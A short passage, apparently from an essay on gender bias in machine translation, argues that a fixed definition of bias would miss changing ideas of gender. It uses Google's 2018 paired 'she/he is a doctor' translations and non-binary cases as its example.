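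A permanent definition would also have to allow for changes in language. Savoldi and colleagues argue that the study of bias cannot be fully standardised, partly because ideas about gender keep changing. In 2018, Google began to show "she is a doctor" beside "he is a doctor" and treated the two versions as the remedy for bias. Under a definition fixed that year on the same basis, a system would have counted as unbiased even if it could not translate a sentence about a non-binary doctor.
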